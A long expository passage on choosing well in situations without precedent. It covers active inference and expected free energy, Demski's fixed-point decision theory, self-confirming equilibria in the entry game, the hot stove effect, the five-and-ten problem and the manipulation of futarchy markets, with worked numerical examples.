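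The liar might reason that she should keep a list of her lies because she often lies without thinking and a list would make her notice. Whether it would is a factual question about liars, and the best evidence comes from people who have tried to stop lying, including those who failed. Doctors similarly learned how a healthy body fights an infection by studying people who had caught one.

Johnson also points to a possible regress: if virtue includes a disposition to improve oneself, a person might lack that disposition too, and would then need another one to acquire it. Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that the series can end. Someone who can't bear to think about her faults may do better to build up her confidence first, and a virtuous person could be disposed to do that. In other cases there may be no right act.

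Nieswandt and Hlobil give the example of a person with deep sexist beliefs who has to hire a carer for her sick mother. The best candidate is a man, and she wrongly expects men to be cold and aggressive. She wrongs her mother if she hires him, because she believes he is unsuitable, and she wrongs him if she hires a woman out of prejudice. Nieswandt and Hlobil accept that the virtuous person's dispositions may "simply give out at this point", but the mother still needs a carer. Comparing consequences won't help the daughter while she relies on her own beliefs, because they make the man seem the worse choice. She would do better to let someone without her prejudice choose, but she is unlikely to think of that unless she already doubts her own judgement.

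## Active inference and models of whole plans

A person who can predict the results of her own plans may not need to copy an expert or imagine an ideal agent. *Active inference*, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, relies on such predictions. It describes an agent that expects good outcomes and acts to make them happen. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, give the example of a blood temperature of 37°C, which an organism expects and acts to maintain. Active inference therefore also starts from a prediction about a successful agent, in this case oneself.

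In planning by inference, an agent assumes success and works back to the actions that probably led to it. In active inference, the agent instead predicts the outcomes of each plan, including the bad ones, and compares them with the outcomes it prefers.

### The model, the preferences and the score

The agent needs a *generative model*, a probabilistic model of how hidden states and actions produce observations. A walker can see the clouds, but whether the storm will last is a hidden state. Her model contains the probability of dark clouds in a lasting storm and in a passing one, and the probability of each outcome if she presses on or turns back. She uses the clouds to update her beliefs about the storm, then uses those beliefs to predict the results of each plan, which is usually a fixed sequence of actions.

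Her preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes. She might give arriving by dark a probability of 0.90, a night in the hut 0.09 and getting hurt 0.01. These numbers represent how often she would like each outcome to happen, not how likely she thinks it is. Their logarithms serve as utilities.

She then gives each plan a score called its *expected free energy*, where lower is better. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, define it as the sum of two terms:

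G(plan) = risk + ambiguity

*Risk* is the distance between the outcomes she predicts and the outcomes she prefers. If q(o) is the predicted probability of outcome o under the plan and c(o) is its preferred probability, then:

risk = sum over outcomes of q(o) × ln(q(o) / c(o))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

*Ambiguity* measures how unpredictable an agent's observations would be even if she knew the hidden state. It is the average *entropy* of the observations in the states she expects to reach. Entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the possibilities, so it is 0 for a certainty and 0.69 for a coin toss. Suppose a walker in clear air always sees a marker when she is on the path and never when she is off it, but in fog she sees a marker half the time wherever she is. A route through clear air has an ambiguity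 of 0, and a route through fog has an ambiguity of 0.69. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) compares avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys at night under the streetlight first, because a person can see whether they are there. The weakness of this strategy is that she may have dropped them somewhere else.

In the simplest version, a plan's probability is proportional to exp(−G). A common fuller version also includes habits:

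P(plan) is proportional to E(plan) × exp(−γ × G(plan))

E, the strength of the habit, is the plan's probability before the agent considers its score. The *precision* γ determines how much the scores count. At a precision of zero the agent follows its habits, and at a very high precision it nearly always picks the plan with the lowest score. Some versions add a term for how well each plan explains what the agent has already observed, which matters once a plan is under way. Success conditioning similarly multiplies an old probability by a measure of how well the action does, but that measure comes from a record of successes, whereas G comes from a prediction.

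### Guidance without a precedent

Friston and colleagues contrast agents that plan with agents that only react, and this difference is the best argument for active inference in situations an agent has never encountered. One example of a reactive agent is a program that keeps a table of learned values, with a row for each state and a column for each action. If the program reaches a state it has never visited, the row for that state contains nothing useful. An agent with a generative model can combine what it knows from elsewhere into a prediction about the new state.

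The walker at the missing bridge can do this. She knows something about how hard fast water pushes, how deep the river usually is and how well she keeps her footing. Suppose she concludes that wading has a 70% chance of getting her to the village and a 30% chance of injuring her, and that she could certainly spend the night in a nearby hut instead. With the preferences above, wading has a risk of 0.84 and the hut has a risk of 2.41. If she has no habit either way and the precision is 1, she wades with probability 83%. She can work this out even if nobody has faced the missing bridge before, but the result depends on how accurate her 70% estimate is.

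The method also accounts for differences between agents. A visitor can include in her model that she is not a guide, and the squash player can include the chance that she will lose her temper on her way to shake her opponent's hand.

### A near tie in the storm

The same preferences give a stranger result in the storm on the pass. The visitor uses the results of the hundred walkers who met the storm as her predictions. Once her walk ends, she will see the outcome clearly, so ambiguity is zero and only risk matters.

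| | Turn back | Press on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of arriving, hut, injury | 0, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 |
| Expected log preference | −2.52 | −3.28 |
| Entropy of predicted outcomes | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Risk | 2.32 | 2.33 |

With a precision of 1 and no habits, she turns back with probability 50.3%, so she is almost indifferent between a plan that injures one person in twenty and one that injures half.

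Her preferences are not to blame. The expected log preference is the average of ln c(o) over the predicted outcomes, which is an expected utility with log preferences as the utilities. It favours turning back by 0.76. If she used it as her score in place of risk, she would turn back with probability 68%. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, show where the difference comes from by rewriting the formula:

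risk = −(expected log preference) − (entropy of predicted outcomes)

In this formula, higher entropy lowers a plan's score, and lower scores are better. Pressing on has the less predictable outcome, which lowers its score by 0.74 and cancels nearly all of its disadvantage.

Da Costa and colleagues describe the preference for entropy as keeping options open. That description fits a walker who chooses a junction with many onward paths, but not one who risks a broken leg, which would leave her few options. The entropy can also be read as *information gain*. When outcomes can be observed directly, it equals the amount the visitor expects to learn by seeing how her walk ends. Pressing on would teach her more, because she is less sure beforehand whether she will get hurt, but she would learn this too late for it to help her on this walk.

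The bonus can also change the decision at the bridge. If the walker put her chance of wading across safely at 40% and her chance of injury at 60%, expected log preference would favour the hut, but expected free energy would still favour wading, giving it a probability of 57%.

A plan that is certain to get the visitor to the village by dark has a risk of 0.11. A plan that gets her there 90% of the time, leaves her in the hut 9% of the time and injures her 1% of the time has a risk of zero, because these probabilities match her preferences exactly. Oddly, she would therefore choose the second plan, although its expected log preference is lower.

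### Is expected utility a special case?

Da Costa and colleagues obtain expected utility by removing ambiguity and the value of information from expected free energy. The algebra is correct, but an agent that uses the whole formula can have ordinary preferences and still fail to maximise expected utility, as in the storm example.

They prove a more precise connection. Raise each preferred probability to the power β and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This multiplies the differences between log preferences by β. A person who maximises expected utility makes the same choices after such a change, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference to her. The visitor's choices in the storm do change:

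| β | Preference for arriving, hut, injury | Probability of turning back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.703, 0.222, 0.074 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.990, 0.0099, 0.0001 | 68% |
| 5 | nearly 1, 0.00001, almost 0 | 95% |

As β grows without limit, making the agent's preferences sharper, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties. Expected utility is therefore a limiting case of active inference. An agent that follows the full formula with milder preferences needs to get their strength right as well as their order and relative size.

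*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* defends the difference as a useful aversion to risk. In its example, an agent starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze and has two moves. One top arm pays $1,000 for each move spent there, the other costs the same, and a cue in the bottom arm shows which is which. An agent that reads the cue first ends with $1,000. An agent that tries a top arm at random ends with $2,000 or nothing, an average of $1,000. An agent that maximises expected reward has no preference between the two, but an active inference agent reads the cue.

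The formula doesn't seem to produce this caution by itself. The example sets the log preferences equal to the dollar amounts, so a top arm has the same average log preference as the cue. The agent also predicts two equally likely results for each of these first moves, so the entropies are equal. Caution would have to come from preferences that count a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and an expected utility maximiser can have those too. According to the defence, changing the loss from $1,000 to $1,001 would indeed make the reward maximiser read the cue, but adjusting rewards by hand until the behaviour looks right is difficult in complicated settings. Avoiding that work is a practical advantage only if the formula already gives the right behaviour, and in the storm it comes close to recommending the more dangerous plan.

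### What a walker can take with her

A walker in a situation she has never encountered can still use her model of consequences and her preferences, but her habits are a poor guide there. Suppose years in the valley have made her habit of carrying on nine times as strong as her habit of turning back. In the storm, where the two plans' scores are almost equal, she would carry on with probability 90%. The precision would have to exceed about 160 before she became more likely to turn back than to carry on. She could set her habits aside in new situations, but only if she recognised them as new. A plan with a habit strength of zero keeps a probability of zero however good its score is, just as an untried action does in success conditioning.

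Preferences can have gaps as well. At the missing bridge, a farmer might offer the walker a bed. If her preferences cover only the village, the hut and injury, a night at the farm has zero probability under them. The risk formula then divides by zero, and any plan that might end at the farm has infinite risk. She would reject the bed as firmly as a fatal fall. To avoid this, she has to add the new outcome to her preferences, which requires deciding how much she values it.

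The model of consequences is the most useful of the three, but an agent needs a source for it. The visitor's model of the storm came from a hundred walkers, including those who got hurt. An agent that learns only from its own attempts may have a much worse model of the places it avoids.

### Bacteria that never learned to run

Tschantz and colleagues tested this with simulated agents loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food by moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical. At each step an agent senses whether it is facing towards the source. It can then run forwards or tumble, which leaves it facing in a random direction. The way to reach the source is to run when facing it and tumble when not. The agents had to learn what running and tumbling do, and they chose their actions during learning in one of four ways:

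- Goal-directed agents chose the action most likely to leave them facing the source.
- Information-seeking agents chose the action they expected to learn most from.
- Active inference agents added the value of the goal to the value of the information.
- Random agents did either at random.

After 4,000 learning steps, the researchers gave each agent a further 1,000 steps and counted it as a failure unless it ended up more than 50 units closer to the source. All agents used active inference in this test, so any difference came from the models they had learned. Of the goal-directed agents, 36% failed, while none of the others did. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps made no difference.

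Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed models. It predicted that tumbling was more likely than running to leave the agent facing the source, even when the agent already faced it. The agent therefore always tumbled, and because it never ran, it never got the evidence that would have corrected the model. The researchers call this a "bad bootstrap".

Goal-directed agents had the least accurate models overall, but they made the most accurate predictions about the actions they chose. An agent that checked its model only against its own experience would therefore find little wrong with it. Preferences also affected which parts of a model became accurate. When the researchers reversed the goal, so that agents preferred to face away from the source, the active inference and goal-directed agents learned mostly about running in that direction. This suggests that a model an agent learned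 while pursuing one goal may be a poor guide for pursuing another.

Adding the value of information solved the problem. When an active inference agent started with a failed model, it tumbled for about 900 steps. It expected to learn less and less from tumbling, while the expected information from running stayed the same. Eventually running scored higher, so the agent tried it, found that it worked and kept doing it.

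Besides risk and ambiguity, this remedy requires the agent to track how uncertain it is about its own model and to value actions that reduce this uncertainty. Running was harmless to the simulated bacteria, but a walker who tried the pass out of curiosity might get hurt. If she expects the pass to be bad enough, her fear of it will outweigh the value of information, and she will stay away without ever finding out whether she was right.

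### When events depart from the plan

Even with a good model, a fixed sequence of actions contains no instructions for situations outside its course. If a walker plans to walk for two hours, cross the bridge and turn left, her plan doesn't cover what to do if the bridge is missing. She can make a new plan when she gets there, and active inference agents normally do replan after each step. But if she chose her plan by scoring fixed sequences, her first step may already have been wrong, because the scores leave out how she would respond to what she sees.

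Suppose a walker can go straight to a hut, or first climb a ridge to see the weather beyond it, which is fine half the time and stormy otherwise. If she goes on from the ridge, she reaches a village in fine weather but gets hurt in a storm. If she turns back at the ridge, she reaches the hut late. Suppose reaching the village is worth 10, the hut 8, the hut late 7.5 and injury 0.

| Plan | Expected utility |
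|---|---|
| Go straight to the hut | 8 |
| Climb, then go on whatever the weather | 5 |
| Climb, then turn back whatever the weather | 7.5 |
| Climb, then go on only if the weather is fine | 8.75 |

The best plan is not a fixed sequence of actions, so an agent that compares only sequences will go straight to the hut.

Standard active inference judges a first action by adding up a weight for every sequence that begins with it, including sequences whose later steps the agent would never choose once it saw the situation. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. A recursive version called *sophisticated inference* scores each action by assuming the agent will choose well in whatever state comes next. It maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both results require that the agent knows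 how its actions change the world, that it infers hidden states exactly, and that its preferences are taken to the sharp limit, where β grows without bound. They warn that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference, so it may do less well in practice.

In that limit, the recursive scheme matches *backward induction*. The agent starts with the last decision and finds the best action in every state where it might face that decision. It then does the same for each earlier decision, back to the present. The resulting policy covers every state in the model, including states that the agent will avoid. *Active inference and learning* also extends the theory from fixed sequences to policies of this kind. The agent can therefore have good instructions for a place where no successful agent has been, as long as the place is in its model.

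This takes a great deal of calculation. With two actions and twenty steps there are over a million sequences, and the states that might follow each action add further branches. Friston and colleagues propose *inductive planning*, which needs less calculation. The agent works backwards from a goal to identify states from which it can make no progress, then penalises plans that lead to them. They apply the method to a maze and to the Tower of Hanoi. If a walker's model gave her no chance of reaching the village over the pass, the method would keep her off the pass. But if she were already somewhere from which she couldn't reach the village, the penalty wouldn't help her. She would still have to compare the hut with an injury, and a goal of reaching the village doesn't rank them.

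### Disagreement about the formula

In the storm, the visitor could see plainly how her walk had ended. When observations are less reliable, it matters whether an agent's preferences concern hidden states or observations, and researchers have not settled on one definition of expected free energy. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, examine four formulas in use:

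- risk over states plus ambiguity
- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- a score that falls as information gain and expected log preference rise
- a score that combines the entropy of states with an "expected energy"

They try to derive all four formulas from one definition. If they start with risk over states, they can justify the definition but recover only two of the formulas. If they start with risk over observations, they can recover all four (two of them as upper limits on the score), but nobody has rigorously justified the definition. The four formulas agree when each observation reveals the state perfectly, so the dispute makes no difference in the storm.

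The two kinds of preference may be incompatible. Suppose a machine is in a good or a bad state and shows a green or a red light. The light is green 60% of the time in the good state and 40% in the bad one. No mixture of states makes it green more than 60% of the time, so a preference for green 80% of the time doesn't correspond to any preference over states. Champion and colleagues calculate from these numbers that the good state would need a probability of 2 and the bad state −1.

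They leave open whether the definitions lead to different behaviour, but the same machine shows that they can. Suppose the agent's preferences give the good state a probability of 0.9, which implies a probability of 0.58 for green. Plan A always reaches the good state, and plan B reaches it 75% of the time. Ambiguity is the same for both plans, so the choice depends on risk. Risk over states is 0.105 for A and 0.092 for B, which favours B. Risk over observations is 0.0008 for A and 0.0018 for B, which favours A. Champion and colleagues stress that working programs can use either definition, but anyone who relies on one needs a reason for choosing it. In this case, an expected-utility maximiser that prefers the good state would choose A.

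### Goals as models

Some people who like the general idea of active inference don't rely on this formula. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo proposes thinking of an intelligent agent's goals as models of how it wants the world to be, instead of as utility functions. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they give a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features. Goal-models are "local but deep". An architect may have a rich idea of the cathedral she wants to build and how its parts fit together, and keep working towards it, without being able to say how much worse another cathedral would be or what gamble between two cathedrals she would accept.

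The proposal describes skilled work well but, as Ngo recognises, is less useful far from the goal. He says a chief executive can steer a company by keeping it on course, but a high school student who wants to become a chief executive must first choose between plans according to how likely each is to succeed. The visitor in the storm is in the student's position. A detailed picture of arriving in the village doesn't help her decide whether to risk an injury to get there, which is the kind of decision utility functions handle. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", and he suggests that people choose their goals and plans to fit their picture of who they are. A person who sees herself as brave might then press on because of that picture, whatever her chances.

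A commenter on the post adds that people often ask themselves what they would expect someone to do in their place, and that the answer can differ from the action most likely to lead to a good outcome.

### Beliefs that cause what they predict

In active inference, an agent's movements follow from its predictions about them. It raises its arm because it predicts that the arm will rise. Abram Demski's *FixDT* (short for "fixed-point decision theory") explores what happens if an agent works this way but doesn't skew its predictions towards success. The theory deals with cases where believing something affects whether it is true, as when a magic door opens only for people who expect it to.

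The agent starts with a function that takes any set of probabilities it might adopt and returns the probabilities that would then be correct. It must adopt a fixed point of this function, which is a set of probabilities that remains correct once adopted. If there are several fixed points, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility. If a door opens exactly when the agent is sure it will, and stays shut when the agent is sure it won't, both beliefs are fixed points, and an agent that wants to get through should choose the first. The agent doesn't need a separate step for choosing actions, because its beliefs affect what happens.

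The agent has difficulty learning what its beliefs control. Suppose a motor switches on more often than the agent predicts whenever the prediction is above 50%, and less often whenever it is below. In an example from a reviewer of the post, a prediction of 60% makes the motor switch on 79% of the time. If the agent raises its prediction to 79%, the motor switches on 92% of the time, and further corrections move the prediction towards 100%. Certainty that the motor will run is therefore an *attractive* fixed point, and the agent can learn it from experience. With the opposite response, a prediction of 90% makes the motor run 76% of the time, and further corrections bring the prediction down to about 50%. Complete certainty is still correct if the agent has it, but if the agent has any doubt, the corrections move its prediction away from certainty. Demski doubts that an agent can learn such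 *repulsive* fixed points, and points out that they may be the best ones. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with settling for the attractive ones.

Demski tries to make the good fixed points attractive by borrowing active inference's skew towards success. In his first attempt, the device that carries out the action, such as a motor, shifts the agent's probabilities towards better outcomes and acts on the result. This could work in the game where going left always wins and going right wins half the time. If the agent predicts left with probability 1/2, a device that conditions on winning goes left with probability 2/3. The agent corrects its prediction to 2/3, the device then goes left with probability 4/5, and the process continues until the agent always goes left.

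But to shift the probabilities in the right direction, the device needs information that left wins more often. Demski objects that this makes the device itself a decision-maker. The more it favours success, the better the results, so it might as well choose the best action according to the agent's beliefs, as classical decision theory prescribes.

In Demski's second attempt, the agent skews its own probabilities. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. About 5% more runs happen than the network forecasts. If honest reporters forecast 100 runs, 105 happen, so they forecast 105 the next week, and after ten weeks they are forecasting 163. The managers therefore tell the reporters to cut each honest forecast by 10%. An honest forecast of 100 is then published as 90, about 95 runs happen, and after ten weeks the honest forecast has fallen to 57.

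Demski objects that the published numbers are no longer *calibrated*. They aren't meant to match how often things happen, so it is unclear why anyone should treat them as probabilities. Demski also objects that viewers may notice the cut and correct for it. They would then react to the honest forecast as before, and the number of runs would rise again.

Active inference researchers differ on whether an agent's expectations need to be accurate. Tschantz and colleagues accept that an agent's model must misrepresent the world in some ways. They regard this as an advantage, because their simulated bacteria could act well with simple, partly inaccurate models. This resolves the worry about calibration only where the errors are harmless. If a visitor's expectation of arriving safely affected her forecast for the storm, she would underestimate her chance of getting hurt.

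Champion and colleagues suggest a better answer, which is to separate the distribution of outcomes the agent forecasts from the distribution of outcomes it wants. The forecasts can then be as accurate as the agent can make them, so the calibration objection no longer applies. But the agent is then comparing consequences, much as Demski said of his first repair, because it forecasts the results of each plan and ranks the plans by how desirable those results are. Only the reward for entropy and information remains distinctive, and it can lead a bacterium to try running and a walker to press on into a storm.

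## Beliefs about what is never tried

Any model of the world includes beliefs about situations the agent avoids, and the agent can succeed without ever testing those beliefs. The simulated bacteria that never ran kept a false belief about running and did badly. An agent that does well can keep a false belief just as easily, because nothing in its experience contradicts it.

### The entry game

Economists study such beliefs with a game between two firms. One firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the firm already there, the incumbent, either starts a price war or shares the market.

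| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 1 | 1 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, this game has two:

- The entrant enters and the incumbent shares. The entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by staying out, and the incumbent would get −1 instead of 1 by fighting.
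- The entrant stays out and the incumbent's strategy is to fight any entry. The entrant would get −1 instead of 0 by entering. The incumbent has no reason to change its strategy, since it gets 2 whatever it plans to do about an entry that never comes.

Suppose a hundred incumbents have gone ten years without a challenge. Half of them would fight an entrant and half would share, but their records are identical because all of them have earned 2 every year. An entrant can't use these records to estimate how often successful incumbents fight, since the observed frequency is 0/0. If success means earning 2, collecting more records won't help, because an incumbent that faces an entrant earns at most 1 and no longer counts as successful.

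### Small mistakes

In 1975 the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to fill this gap, which is to suppose that players occasionally make mistakes. Say the entrant means to stay out but enters by accident with probability ε. The incumbent's expected payoffs are then:

plan to fight: 2 × (1 − ε) − 1 × ε = 2 − 3ε

plan to share: 2 × (1 − ε) + 1 × ε = 2 − ε

If ε is 1%, planning to fight is worth 1.97 and planning to share is worth 1.99. Sharing is better by 2ε, so the two plans are equal only if mistakes are impossible. In a *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium, each strategy must remain a best reply when the other players make some such mistakes, however rare. Planning to fight does not, so only the equilibrium with entry is trembling-hand perfect. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) use a similar game in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* to explain Selten's point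 that a threat to fight isn't credible to an entrant that knows the incumbent's payoffs.

The incumbent in this game knows what the entrant has done. Often a player doesn't know what the others have done, and then it needs beliefs about how the game reached an unexpected point. In David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *sequential equilibrium* (1982), each player's strategy must be the best one at every point in the game, given the player's beliefs there. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of what Bayes' rule gives as mistakes become rarer, when it has a ratio of two small numbers to work with instead of 0/0.

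The answer can depend on which mistakes we assume. Suppose an entrant can enter prepared or unprepared, and the incumbent can't tell which. Sharing gives the incumbent 1 in both cases. Fighting gives it −1 against a prepared entrant but 2 against an unprepared one. The incumbent should therefore fight if it thinks the chance that the entrant is prepared is below one third. An entrant loses money in a fight either way, so if it expects a fight, it stays out. Any entry is then a mistake, and the incumbent's belief depends on how likely each kind of mistake is:

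| Chance of prepared entry | Chance of unprepared entry | Belief that the entrant is prepared, if ε = 0.01 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | 99% | Share |
| ε | ε | 50% | Share |
| ε² | ε | 1% | Fight |

All three beliefs are consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense, but only the last supports the threat that keeps the entrant out. The record can't show which assumption is right, because nobody has entered.

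Dekel and colleagues also point out that an unexpected move may be a slip, or it may show that a player wants something different from what everyone assumed. In Osborne's game from the first section, player 1 can end the game at once with D. If she chooses C instead, player 2 may have to predict whether she will then choose G or H. Suppose 99% of people in player 1's position intend to choose D, while the other 1% have unusual preferences and choose C on purpose. If the majority choose C by mistake once in a thousand times, there is a 91% chance that someone who chooses C has unusual preferences. If they make that mistake one time in ten, the chance is only 9%.

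For this reason, Dekel and colleagues don't require a player's strategy to be optimal at points that the strategy itself rules out, only at points that other players could bring about. The incumbent's response to entry is at such a point, so an entrant that knows the incumbent's payoffs should still expect it to share, based on those payoffs rather than on anything the incumbent has done.

### An entrant that never learns

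Now suppose the entrant doesn't know the incumbent's payoffs and thinks there is an 80% chance of a fight. It values entry at 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so it stays out. In fact the incumbent would share. The entrant earns 1 less each year than it would by entering, but it earns the 0 it expected, so it never has a reason to change its mind.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named this kind of situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, which are correct along the path of play but may be wrong about anything off it. The entrant example fits this definition, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would gain by entering. In games with three players, such mistakes can produce outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. For example, two players may each leave things as they are because they expect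 opposite responses from the third. At least one of them is wrong, but neither finds out because the third player never gets to move.

False beliefs are easier to correct when they lead people to try something. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, imagine a dictator who takes 1 unit of each peasant's corn in peacetime and 4 in wartime. An economist notices that high taxes bring in more and recommends taking 4 units in peacetime too. The peasants then eat their seed instead of planting it, revenue falls to zero, and the dictator discovers the mistake.

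In their example of the opposite error, an investor has two units of capital to place in two countries. A unit produces a total benefit of 3 in a country that grants the investor a monopoly, and 4 in a country that makes it compete. The investor keeps 2 of the 3 but only 1 of the 4, so it prefers monopolies. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor puts both units in the other. An international agency that studies the results will see a benefit of 0 in countries that refuse and 3 or 6 in countries that grant monopolies, and will conclude that monopolies are necessary. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest and each country would get a benefit of 4, but they never refuse at the same time, so the agency never sees this. The agency could work it out if it knew the investor's payoffs, since the investor would rather earn 1 than nothing.

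An agent without that knowledge can experiment. Suppose the entrant thinks the incumbent either always shares, with probability p, or always fights. With n years left, the entrant can enter, stay if the incumbent shares, and leave for good if it fights. The expected payoff of this plan is n × p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(n + 1). That threshold is 50% with one year left and about 9% with ten, so the entrant that put the chance of sharing at 20% should enter if it has ten years left.

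Patience therefore removes many false beliefs, but Fudenberg and Levine report that even very patient players can keep false beliefs about what happens two or more steps off the path of play. They have used the Code of Hammurabi as an example. It settled some accusations by whether the accused survived in a river, which relied on the belief that the guilty were more likely to drown. A belief that lightning strikes the guilty would not have lasted, because anyone who committed a crime and was not struck would have had evidence against it. The river belief concerns events further from what normally happens, so people's occasional experiments are less likely to test it.

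### The hot stove effect

Such errors also persist outside game theory. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the underlying pattern the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Someone who repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't will give up some good options after early bad luck. Denrell and March show that this creates a bias against risky and new options, even in people who don't dislike risk or change.

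A constructed example shows how large the bias can be. An option pays 3 or loses 1 with equal probability, so on average it pays 1, while the alternative always pays nothing. A person keeps choosing the option until her total from it falls below zero, then drops it for good. Half of all people drop it after the first try and another 4% drop it later, so 54% end up avoiding the better option and keep thinking that it loses money. If the option instead pays 1 or loses 3, everyone eventually drops it, including those who were lucky at first. Denrell writes in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this kind of learning corrects overestimates but not underestimates. He extends the theory to people who choose an option less often after bad results without abandoning it.

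Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and unreliable memory all reduce the bias. But they also keep people with bad options for longer. If everyone in the example tried the option five times before judging it, only 19% would be behind by then. But they would also try the bad option five times, and lose 5 on average.

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested this with *BeanFest*, a computer game about beans. According to Fazio's description of the game, the beans range from circular to oblong and have between 1 and 10 speckles. Some types, such as circular beans with few speckles, are good and others are bad. Players have to learn which types are good, and they normally find out about a bean only by eating it. In a version that the software company Millisecond distributes, players start with 100 points and gain or lose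 10 with each bean.

Players learned the bad beans better than the good ones. A player who wrongly thought a bean was good would eat it and find out, but one who wrongly thought a bean was bad would leave it alone. Players also tended to assume that unfamiliar beans were bad. Fazio and colleagues tried several ways of making people more willing to eat the beans, but the difference in learning disappeared only when they told players whether each bean was good or bad, even if the players hadn't eaten it. This is good evidence that the error comes from missing information rather than just a general tendency to remember bad experiences.

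Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, gave people two identical options and manipulated the early results so that one seemed better. Participants could win money in one experiment and avoid something unpleasant in the other. Their choices showed signs of a lasting bias in the experiment with unpleasant events.

*Hot Stove Effect*, a research summary, describes similar patterns in ordinary life. Managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This is weaker evidence than the bean game, since those managers may have learned something true about debt. People who wrongly distrust others avoid them and so never discover their mistake. Friends and employers can break the pattern by getting people to do things they would otherwise avoid.

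### Five dollars or ten

An agent can also have false beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently. *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), also published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with the *five-and-ten problem*. A program that cares only about money can take $5 or $10, so it should take the $10. But the program knows its own source code, so it may be able to work out what it will do. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, the expected value of taking it, given the program's beliefs, is undefined (0/0).

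Suppose the program uses proofs instead of probabilities. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be this statement: "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." The program can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. With enough time, the program will find it and take the $5.
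2. It will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It will not take the $10. In logic, a plain "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
5. Löb's theorem holds that if you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then you can prove P.
6. So P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

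Every step is valid. P is even true, but only because the program doesn't take the $10. The program needs to know what *would* happen if it took the $10, which a plain "if ... then" statement doesn't express. The two meanings of "what a virtuous agent would do" differed in a similar way. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes the program more likely to find the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for proofs about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest. In this simple case it finds the correct proof first and takes the $10. But if the environment is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be shorter than the correct one.

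Adding uncertainty makes the expected value defined, but that value may still be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a machine that always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When it evaluates turning right, it considers only cases in which it is damaged, and so predicts disaster. If it always turns left because of this prediction, it is making a mistake that it will never discover. Selten's method has the same weakness, because the conclusions we draw from an imagined mistake depend on why we suppose it happened.

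The program could also force itself to try each action occasionally, as Garrabrant's left-or-right program did. It must not be able to predict when it will do so, or it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Even then, the results can be misleading. In the essay's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go well because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but if the applicant had a policy of stealing, the interviewer would recognize this and not hire him.

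In the discussion below the essay, Garrabrant mentions the *chicken rule*, under which a program does something else if it proves that it will take a particular action. Such a program can never prove that it won't take the $10, and given enough time it will prove that taking the $10 is worth $10. He warns that the rule might fail in a program that doesn't draw every conclusion from what it has proved. That program might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5", and the original problem would return.

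People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may imagine that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still makes the right choice. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't expect this exact failure to be a big problem for intelligent machines. They use it to show how little we understand about how anyone evaluates actions they know they won't take.

### Predicting disaster for free

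Someone can exploit this gap. In a *futarchy*, an organisation chooses between options by letting people bet on how well each would turn out. It adopts the option with the best forecast and returns all bets on the others because nobody can settle them.

Suppose honest betting gives option A a forecast of 50 and option B a forecast of 70. A bettor who wants A bets so heavily against B that its forecast drops to 40. The organisation adopts A and returns the money he bet on B. By the honest forecasts, the organisation is 20 worse off, but he has lost no money, and nobody can show that he was wrong about B because it was never tried. He risks losing money only if he fails to push B's forecast below A's and the organisation adopts B.

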